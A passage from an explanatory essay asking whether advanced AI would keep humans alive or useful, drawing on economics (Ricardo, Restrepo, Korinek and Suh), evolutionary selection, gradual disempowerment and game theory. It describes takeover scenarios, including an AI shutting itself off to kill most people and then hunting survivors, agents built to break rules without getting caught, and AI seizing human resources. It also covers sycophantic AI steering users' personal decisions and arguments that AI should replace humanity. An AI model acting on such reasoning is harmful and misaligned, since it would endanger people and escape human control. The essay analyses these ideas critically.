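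Matolcsi's promise is some evidence that people in a more successful world would make the same one. But the AI also has to take the possibility of a simulation seriously, and to think that humans are more likely to be running it than beings with other goals. Matolcsi accepts that it might not. He also accepts that his offer wouldn't prevent killing during a takeover, because an AI in a hurry to defeat its rivals might give up several planets for a better chance of controlling the universe.

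### Other civilisations and agents it cannot contact

An AI in the real world might expect to meet other civilisations as it spread. Some of them might value humans and pay for them, or judge how far to trust the AI by how it had treated its creators. Since keeping people alive would take few resources, the AI might do so in case it met such a civilisation. Turchin adds that killing humanity is irreversible, while an AI that spares people can reverse that decision later.

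These reasons support keeping records of people at least as well as they support keeping people alive. Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save brain scans and sell them to aliens. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, so even at almost the speed of light, the two sides would not meet for about 50 million years. Scans would be much easier to store for that long than a living population. The buyers would also have to want humans in particular, and the reader who replied to Greenblatt doubts that many would if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead. An AI worried about its reputation would have a better reason to keep people alive, if the aliens could find out what it had done.

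An AI might even trade with agents it could never contact, an idea known as acausal trade. Suppose humans in another world have built an aligned superintelligence and would use a few planets to prove theorems if this saved people in our world. They can't send a message, but they can work out how an AI like the theorem-proving system would reason. The system can also work out that these humans would prove theorems for it only if they expected AIs like it to spare people. If the system wants theorems proved in other worlds as well as its own, and treats its choice as determining what the humans predicted, it spares the technicians.

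Matolcsi regards his proposal as basically the same trade, described more simply. The simulations give a reason to cooperate even to an AI that rejects this way of making decisions. Without them, the trade requires the AI to care about places it can never reach and to accept a disputed theory of rational choice. Soares said a related argument for cooperating with distant agents had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

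### Survival without control

A reason to keep humans alive may not be a reason to treat them well, or to keep many of them. A commenter on *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a later appeal to future AIs by James Miller and others, worried that such arguments reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of suffering, because few of them give the AI a reason to make people's lives worth living. A critical response with the same title accepts that some of the arguments justify keeping a few humans, but nowhere near the present number.

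People might also live very well without any control. Turchin calculates that if an AI with a galaxy's resources spent a millionth of them on humanity, people would have the energy of 100,000 stars. But the AI would still decide how much to give them and what they could do with it.

Christiano thinks that handing control to AI would be a serious and probably mistaken decision even if nobody died. Greenblatt says that whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people shouldn't change much about what we do now. Soares cares more about the fate of the rest of the universe than about whether a small human population survives. Shulman replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die, so it matters to them whether the warning of extinction is true.

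Matolcsi asks for more than survival. Under his terms, an AI would leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years and intervene only as much as necessary to stop them from destroying themselves. But the AI would decide which of their technologies were too dangerous, and people who disagreed could do nothing about it.

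## Whether humans would remain useful to advanced AI

People would have more say over such decisions if the AI still needed something from them, which is what *b* measures in the inequality. Even if AI could do every job better than people, *b* would not necessarily fall to zero. Economists have known for two centuries that someone can gain from trading with a partner who is worse at everything.

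### How a better producer gains from trade

Suppose the theorem-proving system and its technicians both need computer programs and repaired pumps. In an hour, the system can write 20 programs or repair 4 pumps, while the technicians can write 1 program or repair 2 pumps. The system is better at both jobs, but it could write 5 programs in the time it takes to repair one pump, while the technicians could write only half a program in the time a repair takes them. The technicians therefore have a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning that they give up fewer programs for each pump they repair.

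If the system needs 4 pumps repaired, it can do the work itself in an hour. Or it can write 8 programs in 24 minutes and trade them to the technicians at 2 programs per pump, which saves it 36 minutes. The technicians work for two hours and receive programs that would have taken them eight hours to write. Both sides would gain at any exchange rate between half a program and 5 programs per pump.

David Ricardo made this argument about trade between countries in 1817. It relies on some assumptions that are reasonable for England and Portugal but may not hold for people and a superintelligence:

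- Both parties go on existing, however little they earn.
- Neither can seize the other's resources.
- The AI cannot turn the resources that people live on into more AI.

If the system could use the technicians' food and electricity to run a second copy of itself, the copy would repair 4 pumps an hour, while the technicians repair 2. The system would still gain from trading with the technicians, but it would gain more from replacing them.

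### Smith's argument for well-paid human work

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because AI needs computing power, which is always limited, and people don't. In his example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

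Smith argues that as long as someone has to choose where to use AI, using it for one job means giving up another. Readers often answered that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that a society with more AI is also richer and wants more things done, which raises the value of AI's best uses.

Smith makes an exception for energy, which people and AI both need. If the owners of AI could turn energy directly into more computing, they might bid up its price until people couldn't afford fuel or food. His milder example is the Colorado River, where farming businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He doubts that energy alone will limit AI, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. That suggests chips are limited by something people don't compete for. But much of the difficulty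 of making chips is engineering, and a superintelligence might find an easier way.

Smith also expects governments to step in before people starve. In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stresses that he never claimed good jobs were guaranteed, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. This is a sensible remedy while governments control AI and people own it. But Smith worries that AI might one day own its means of production. Such an AI might not obey those laws.

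### Horses and the cost of living

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies to arguments of this kind. He accepts Ricardo's theorem, but points out that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still do useful work after the arrival of the car, but people sent them to glue factories because feeding a horse isn't always profitable. The theorem also didn't protect Native Americans from Europeans, who could gain more by taking their land than by trading for what they produced on it.

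The United States had over 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960, according to *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*. Tractors replaced many of them. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when they had about 4.1 million horses and mules, according to official figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). Smith thinks feed was not the main problem, since calories became cheaper. Horses also took up urban land and people's time, and both became more valuable in other uses.

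A worker can be in the same position. Suppose a technician needs $40 a day to live, and his repairs free up computing that earns the system $15 a day. If it pays him $10, the system gains $5 and he is $10 better off than without the job, but he can't live on his wage. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts it, comparative advantage "alone doesn't mean you get to eat". *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that it doesn't predict how many jobs there will be or who will receive most of the gains.

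If the system could sell the technician's food and electricity for $40 a day, then *b* would be $15 and *c* would be $40. An indifferent system would do better without him.

We can roughly estimate *c* for farmland. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight on that area into electricity would supply about 70 kilowatts, enough for roughly 70 advanced AI chips and their cooling. If we ignore the cost of panels and chips, an AI that had nowhere else to put panels would gain from feeding a person only if that person was worth more to it than 70 chips running day and night. It would presumably use deserts first, so this comparison would matter only after a great deal of industrial growth.

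*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons why people might do better than horses did. Engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, but AI may not be for people. People can use machines to become more productive. And people own the AI, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make. The second reason is weaker if an AI could operate the machines better than a person. Ownership is the strongest reason, but it helps people only as long as the AI, or whoever controls it, respects their property.

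The number of horses has since recovered. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* estimates it at about 10 million, counting only horses. But as Soares noted, people keep horses mostly because they like them.

### Wages once machines can do every job

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat work as a large number of small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. At first, automation raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive and the remaining tasks still require people. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks left. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks require, so some have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work.

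Let *K* be the amount of work that the economy's machines can do and *L* the amount that its people can do. Wages reach this floor when the share of tasks that machines can do rises to

*K* / (*K* + *L*).

If machines can do ten times as much work as people, wages reach their floor when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Only people can still do the last 9% of tasks, but there are too many workers for this to keep wages high.

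The outcome depends on how many tasks are hard to automate. If machines automate everything within five years, wages in the model collapse after about three. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, and people invest in new machines quickly enough, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as judge and priest, which people might reserve for one another even if machines could do them. Enough such jobs would keep wages up, although this again assumes that people decide who does what.

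Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. In a simulation where such inputs receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the floor after 25, even though some tasks always need a human. This is close to Smith's exception for energy.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy where AI can do any useful work if it has enough computing. A person's wage then has a ceiling:

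wage ≤ *A* × *C*,

where *C* is the amount of computing needed to replicate the person's work and *A* is the value of what each unit of it could produce elsewhere. Suppose that an hour of pump repair takes 3 units of computing, each of which could earn $5 doing something else. No employer would pay a technician more than $15 an hour, because the AI could do the job for that. If AI and people both repair pumps, competition between employers also keeps the wage from falling below $15, since each hour of human work frees $15 of computing. In jobs that only people still do, they earn less than the ceiling. Otherwise, employers would automate those jobs too.

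More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower this ceiling. If every job needed half as much computing, *C* would halve but *A* would double, because each unit of computing would produce twice as much. The ceiling would stay the same, which supports Smith's reply about cheap computing. But if only pump repair became easier to automate, the technician's ceiling would fall to about $7.50.

Restrepo argues that AI wouldn't leave any essential work entirely to people for long, though comparative advantage might suggest it would. Growth depends on what he calls "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Computing keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so any bottleneck work that only people did would hold back the whole economy. AI therefore ends up doing all of it, either alone or alongside people. People may keep some work that the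 economy can grow without, such as hospitality or crafts.

Restrepo still finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they would stay outside the zone only if their work was worth at least as much there. The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them, and wages could fall. Restrepo answers that people also own land and energy, so their total income would still rise.

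Others rely on ownership in the same way. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that wages might fall below what people need to stay alive. But Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to live far better than now because they would have income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs and so has an interest in this conclusion. Restrepo has also advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025. These economic arguments may be right, but they assume that nobody takes people's property, and an AI with no use for human workers might see little reason to pay them rent.

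Even if their property were safe, people would contribute a tiny share of output. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain, and of 10<sup>54</sup> for the computing that civilisation might eventually have. At those figures, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of total computing. He points out that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with such AI, "we would not be missed." The value of *b* would be above zero, but almost any other use of the resources people live on would be worth more.

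### Trading with ants

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's paper formalises a common metaphor, in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. People usually use this metaphor to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us, since we don't trade with ants.

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, questions the comparison between humans and ants in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023). Ants are small and weak, but they could do many useful things for us, such as cleaning places we can't reach, chasing away other insects, or leaving our kitchens before we put down poison. We could give them sugar in return. Grace argues that we don't trade with them because we can't explain what we want. People can already talk to AI systems, so this main obstacle to trading with ants would not stop an AI from trading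 with us.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks weakness alone rules out trade. But trade requires more than understanding an offer. An ant would also have to remember the agreement and get the rest of the colony to keep it. People can do this with one another, but an AI might want agreements that depend on ideas people can't grasp, or that require people to respond thousands of times faster than they can.

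The AI would also have to trust people. Suppose a technician's work is worth $15 a day to the AI, but there is a 1% chance each day that he does $2,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 a day, so the AI would be better off without him, even if he worked for free.

Communication doesn't guarantee a fair exchange. Dogs understand a good deal of what we want, but we mostly own them instead of trading with them. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and still forced them to work. An AI that could explain its wishes to people might offer them wages, but if it were powerful enough, it could also order them to work or persuade them to work for little in return.

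The most serious difficulty with Grace's argument is that we would hire ants partly because we can't build machines as small, cheap and capable as they are. A superintelligence might be able to build something better than a human for any job. Under Grace's argument, people would be protected in the long run only if they remained cheaper than the best such machine, counting the land and energy they use.

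### What AI needs from people today

For now, AI depends heavily on people, who mine the metals, make the chips, build the data centres and keep the power stations running. If they all stopped work, most AI systems would probably shut down within days or weeks as electricity failed, and nobody would make replacements for broken parts. So *b* is currently very large for almost any goal an AI system could have.

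Computing is also still scarce compared with human brainpower. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second for all the world's AI computing in 2025. If a brain performs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, eight billion brains have between 800 and 800,000 times as much computing power. AI computing that doubled every year would take about 10 years to catch up on the low estimate and 20 on the high one. This comparison is crude because it ignores how well brains and computers use their operations.

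A more direct estimate counts AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers, compared with about 3.6 billion workers worldwide. But with efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents, and Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Computing is therefore limited, as Smith argues, but the limit is quickly becoming less restrictive.

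Physical work may need people for longer. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that machines often find it harder to see, walk and handle objects than to do mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this to Restrepo's model of the economy by assuming that physical tasks take more computing. People can then keep essential physical work for a long time, and their share of income need not vanish. They keep that work indefinitely only if machines can never do it or the supply of computing stops growing.

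A superintelligence could be far better than people at physics and still need a technician to change a pump, but it could also work on robotics. Research on AI and robot design is largely coding, mathematics and the analysis of experiments, which Moravec's paradox suggests will be easier to automate than manual work. In Restrepo's model, AI that does science makes all later computing more productive. Today's robots may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI would depend on people for physical work once it did most of the research.

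AI's dependence on people to make chips is another temporary protection. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chipmaking equipment to be a bottleneck in the short term, but machines can eventually produce more of both. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Until then, people's bargaining power would depend on how much an AI could produce without them.

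AI also relies on human institutions. A company that runs data centres needs contracts, banks, courts and police to get electricity and keep out thieves. A system that wanted to buy chips from people would have good reason to keep these institutions working. But Restrepo counts decision-making and keeping order as essential work that AI will eventually do. AI systems might need laws to deal with one another, but those laws wouldn't have to protect people.

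A supply chain that is 99% automated can still stop if the people who do the last 1% leave, so even a small remaining need for human labor could matter a great deal. But that need wouldn't protect everyone. An AI that needed 10 million miners, engineers and technicians, along with the people who fed and cared for them, might still have no use for most of humanity.

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people. If it wanted servants, it would have them build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths and connect AI to everything. He points out that people are already doing all this cheaply, and that they believe it was their own idea.

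This describes the present dependence well, but Stock also describes how it could end. He doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity, but in his scenario it would wait about a century while people and AI together built robots to run the factories and do everything else that people do now. People would meanwhile forget how to farm or keep warm without AI. Then the AI would switch itself off. Stock supposes that 95% of people would be dead within months, after which the AI would restart and use its robots to hunt down the survivors. An AI might have no reason to do this, and switching off everywhere would carry risks of its own. But the plan would be possible only because people had spent the century helping to build robots that could replace them.

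## Replacement of humans without an attack

The AI in Stock's scenario spends a century preparing to get rid of people. AI could also replace people without planning to. Companies and governments might hand one job after another to AI because it does the work better, until people had little influence left. Or people might decide that AI deserved to inherit the world, and step aside.

### Selection among competing AI systems

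In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour AI systems that look after themselves at people's expense. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three because customers will want agents with different goals and limits, developers will base new versions on old ones, and the most successful agents will attract more users and imitators.

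Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because a lioness without cubs mates again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Similarly, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better. An agent that has become part of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it will tend to last longer. If months pass without a mistake, the company will probably stop checking the agent's work. Even if some developers build considerate agents, competitors can build less considerate ones and take their customers.

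Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is how much of the trait an agent has, *w* is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers differences between an agent and its successors, such as the effects of retraining.

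Suppose 1% of agents break rules whenever they can get away with it, and this gives them 5% more successors than other agents. Without retraining, they would become the majority after about 95 generations. That would take about eight years with a new generation every month, or three months with one every day. Developers could stop the spread by correcting about 5% of the rule-breakers' successors in each generation, provided they could recognise them.

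### Breeding AI like domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this is likely to make it selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and most breeds are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. This selection makes the first term of the Price equation negative for aggression. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more an evolutionary process is directed by intelligent planners, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

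*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) defines an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People still decided which AI models to develop and release, so Boudry considered AI domesticated. He doubts that fierce competition between companies would change this, because customers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely too, but flying has become much safer. Governments also have no use for a weapon that might turn on them.

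The comparison with airlines works best where customers can recognise a danger and would suffer from it themselves. But a company may profit from an agent that quietly breaks the law while other people bear the harm, as they do with pollution. In Hendrycks's example, the company itself asks for an agent that won't get caught. Breeders also can't select for traits they can't observe, and Hendrycks points out that an agent could spread by merely appearing useful.

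Heylighen, who sides with Boudry and Friederich, is more worried that selection for usefulness will make AI sycophantic. Sycophantic AI would confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make their views more extreme.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another. They therefore disagree partly about how long people will control which AI systems reproduce. That control will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work of designing and choosing their successors.

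### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Even a perfectly obedient AI could help replace humans if it obeyed an institution that no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without it. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Businesses mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them get by working.

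The inequality for AI also applies to a state, with *b* as what the state would lose if people stopped contributing. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that halved these taxes would reduce total revenue by 40%, so the state has to keep most people reasonably content. It also has reason to educate them, since skilled workers pay more tax. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens largely because states relied on them for money and soldiers.

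Companies then replace most workers with AI, and the state taxes the profits. Once people supply only 5% of the state's revenue, the same strike reduces it by 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and need everyone else less. Oil doesn't always have this effect, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian state still needed Norwegians to work, staff its offices and serve in its army.

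Next, the state automates its police and army, perhaps because a rival has done so. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Replacing soldiers with drones removes both constraints. AI surveillance might also let the state break up a protest before it starts.

AI then replaces most officials and judges, because it works faster and doesn't take bribes. The law becomes so complicated that people can't follow it without AI. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law means.

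Life might still be very good at this point, with less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The state might cut pensions to pay for data centres, and citizens would be unable to stop it. This could happen even if every AI did what its operators asked and nobody intended the result.

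Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society would keep the others in check. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job, people would still have incomes, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Culture could also stop depending on people. In the past, an ideology that killed enough of its followers would run out of people to spread it, but AI could keep spreading such an ideology without them.

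### Whether people would stop it

People would presumably still own the AI. A critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that its profits would therefore go to humans, who could have AI invest the money and could heavily tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. Because ownership is very unequal, the critic expects power to pass to a small number of investors, executives and officials. They would have little reason to let themselves be pushed aside, truthful AI advisers could warn them if that was about to happen, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

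This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it wouldn't help a citizen whose pension the state had cut. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces property rights. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn a living after losing them.

People might also keep their formal authority but lose their real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the King, who doesn't decide how to spend them. But British monarchs lost their power partly through open conflict. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was overthrown. If this is a guide, people in power would probably notice that they were losing it and fight to keep it.

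Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that AI would provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of advanced AI might similarly transform a society before the AI arrived. Jedlička calls such a transformation a "social singularity".

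In the example, resistance would work best early on, while a strike could still cost the state 40% of its revenue. People who waited until their pensions fell would have little left to withhold. But AI would probably make many people richer at first, so they might see no reason to strike. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competitors would displace any company or country that held back. Jedlička gives good reasons to think the process wouldn't be smooth, but he doesn't show that people would win.

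The critic adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The state in the example might govern better than any human government, but if it began to govern badly, citizens would have no way to correct it.

### What people already hand over

The 2026 study that comes closest to testing the thesis is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), which looks at individuals. It used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for whether they might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

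Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some conversations of 50, 100 or more exchanges, Claude kept writing romantic messages for a user to send and told the user when to send them. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different users were giving feedback. Users approved of the moderate and severe conversations more often than average. This fits Heylighen's worry about sycophancy, and it weakens the argument that customers' choices will lead to good AI, since customers may prefer an AI that is bad for them.

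The study shows that some people already let AI make personal decisions when nothing forces them to, but it doesn't show that states or economies are drifting away from human interests. Sharma and colleagues expect people to have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams win while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, institutions could begin to drift while people still hold most of the jobs. A more direct test of this drift would use measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

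### The view that AI successors would be welcome

Some people would be glad to see AI take humanity's place. Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk mainly concern causes and forecasts, but the dispute over whether AI should replace humanity is largely about values.

Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, according to a New York Times report. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose account Hendrycks quotes, says Page believes that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

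Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone. He argues that humans succeeded earlier species and that it is arrogant to think our own form should last forever. Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, would want AI to take over only if it were a "worthy successor", by which he means that it is conscious and can keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value.

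Hendrycks answers views like Page's by arguing that evolution does not aim at what is good. It gave people a taste for sugar and a tendency to favour their own kind. It also produces arms races that cause suffering and often leave species no better off than their ancestors. AIs that evolved through unrestrained competition might live in constant conflict, which would be bad for them as well. Sutton may be right that humans needn't last forever, but this doesn't make it acceptable to kill the people alive now. Faggella's condition avoids some of these problems, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI meets it.

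In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett suggests that a slow and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Barnett compares it to the aristocracy's loss of influence during the industrial revolution, which most people don't regret. The analogy supports a smaller share of power for humans better than it supports their disappearance. The aristocrats mostly kept their lives and much of their property, and other humans gained what they lost.

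### Digital minds that need less to live well

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) consider "super-beneficiaries", minds that could get far more welfare than people from the same resources. A digital mind might run much faster than a brain, need less energy, feel greater pleasure and copy itself in minutes. The paper also discusses minds whose interests might matter more than ours even if the amount of welfare were the same.

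Suppose that a digital mind uses as much power as a human body, but thinks ten times as fast and enjoys each hour of experience twice as much. It then gets 20 times as much welfare from that power as a person does. An argument for replacing humans could run as follows:

1. Digital minds can have welfare, and it matters as much as ours.
2. They can get more welfare than people from the same resources.
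3. We should bring about the greatest total welfare, whoever has it.
4. People use resources that could support digital minds instead.

An AI that accepted all this might cut off the technicians' food and electricity to run happier minds. It would still care about the technicians, so *v* in the inequality would be above zero, but *c* would include the welfare of everyone who could take their place.

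Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this. They suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Someone who cared only about total welfare would give up almost nothing by accepting it. If civilisation used all the Sun's energy, the human share would give each of eight billion people about a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses today.

Many people would reject the third premise. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't wronged anyone, but killing a child is among the worst things a person can do. On this view, people who already exist have claims to life that possible digital minds lack, and creating 20 happy minds doesn't make up for killing one person.

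In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that artificial minds could matter morally and hope that humanity will one day build superintelligence. But they doubt that one built in a hurry would necessarily be conscious. Even a conscious one might not want to create other flourishing minds, and it could fill the galaxies with things that no one would be there to enjoy.

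Someone who wants to maximise expected welfare could still favour replacement while doubting that digital minds are conscious. With the figures above, replacing a person would increase expected welfare if the digital mind had more than a 5% chance of being conscious. But the doubt is a strong reason to find out first, because replacement would be very hard to reverse and, as Hendrycks points out, waiting would lose very little by comparison, even assuming a future on a cosmic scale.

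Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that valuing AI minds requires giving up human ones. They would like people to share the universe with many very different kinds of minds, which wouldn't be possible if the first superintelligence took everything for itself. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would also leave room for both, though someone would have to make sure humans kept their 0.01%.

Competition might also make people more willing to accept replacement. The critic of gradual disempowerment describes a future in which companies do better by giving AI more freedom to pursue its own aims. The people who profit come to believe that AI deserves this freedom, because the belief justifies what they are already doing. They also choose AI advisers that play down the risks. People in this future might sincerely welcome their successors, but their consent would be poor evidence that replacement was good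 for them.

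## Whether mutual need can keep the relationship good for humans

People could resist being replaced, or at least bargain over it, as long as AI needed something they could withhold. The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for people would often have reason to limit what it took from them. Mohseni argues that bargaining would stop protecting people as AI became less dependent on them. Both use game theory, and they disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what the AI still wants from people.

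### Why an uncaring AI might limit what it takes

Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. He begins with an AI that governments can still punish, then weakens people's position step by step.

The threat of punishment deters theft only if enforcement costs people less than the theft does. After a theft, people can accept the loss, or they can pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by capping its electricity. Suppose the theft costs them 10. If enforcement costs 6, they will enforce, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc, as long as the punishment would be worse for it than paying. If enforcement costs 12, people will let the theft go, so the AI will steal.

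Now suppose that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. If the local AI steals everything, it gets *S* once and only *s* in each later period, because people have left. If it takes a moderate amount, which Thompson calls skimming, people stay and it gets *T* every period. He assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. Let *δ* be the value the AI places today on one unit of gain in the next period, so that a patient AI has a *δ* close to 1. The AI does at least as well by skimming if

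*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims as long as *δ* is at least 0.5. But people can credibly threaten to leave only if they have somewhere better to go, and they wouldn't if the rivals agreed not to compete.

People might keep some of what they produce even if they had no rival to flee to. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who has settled there does better to tax it, because he will be there for the next harvest. If an AI took all the zinc people mined, they would likewise have little reason to mine more. Taxing is better for the AI than stealing when the same inequality holds, with *T* as the tax and *s* as what the AI could still steal each period once production had fallen.

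Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal to make AI safer by training it to care only about the near future, because a powerful AI of that kind would have more reason to plunder. But even an AI that could run forever might take what it could now if it expected a rival to displace it next year.

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. If people have a large stock of zinc, it steals the stock. So they produce only what they need for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Let *E* be what the AI gains from buying zinc, *I* what it gains from ignoring people and working on something else, and *β* the discount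 it applies because it has to wait for delivery. It pays in advance if

*β* ≥ *I* / *E*.

If buying is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI buys only if *β* is at least 0.75. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence. Thompson considers this the bleakest of his cases, although people the AI pays in advance do better in his model than those it taxes.

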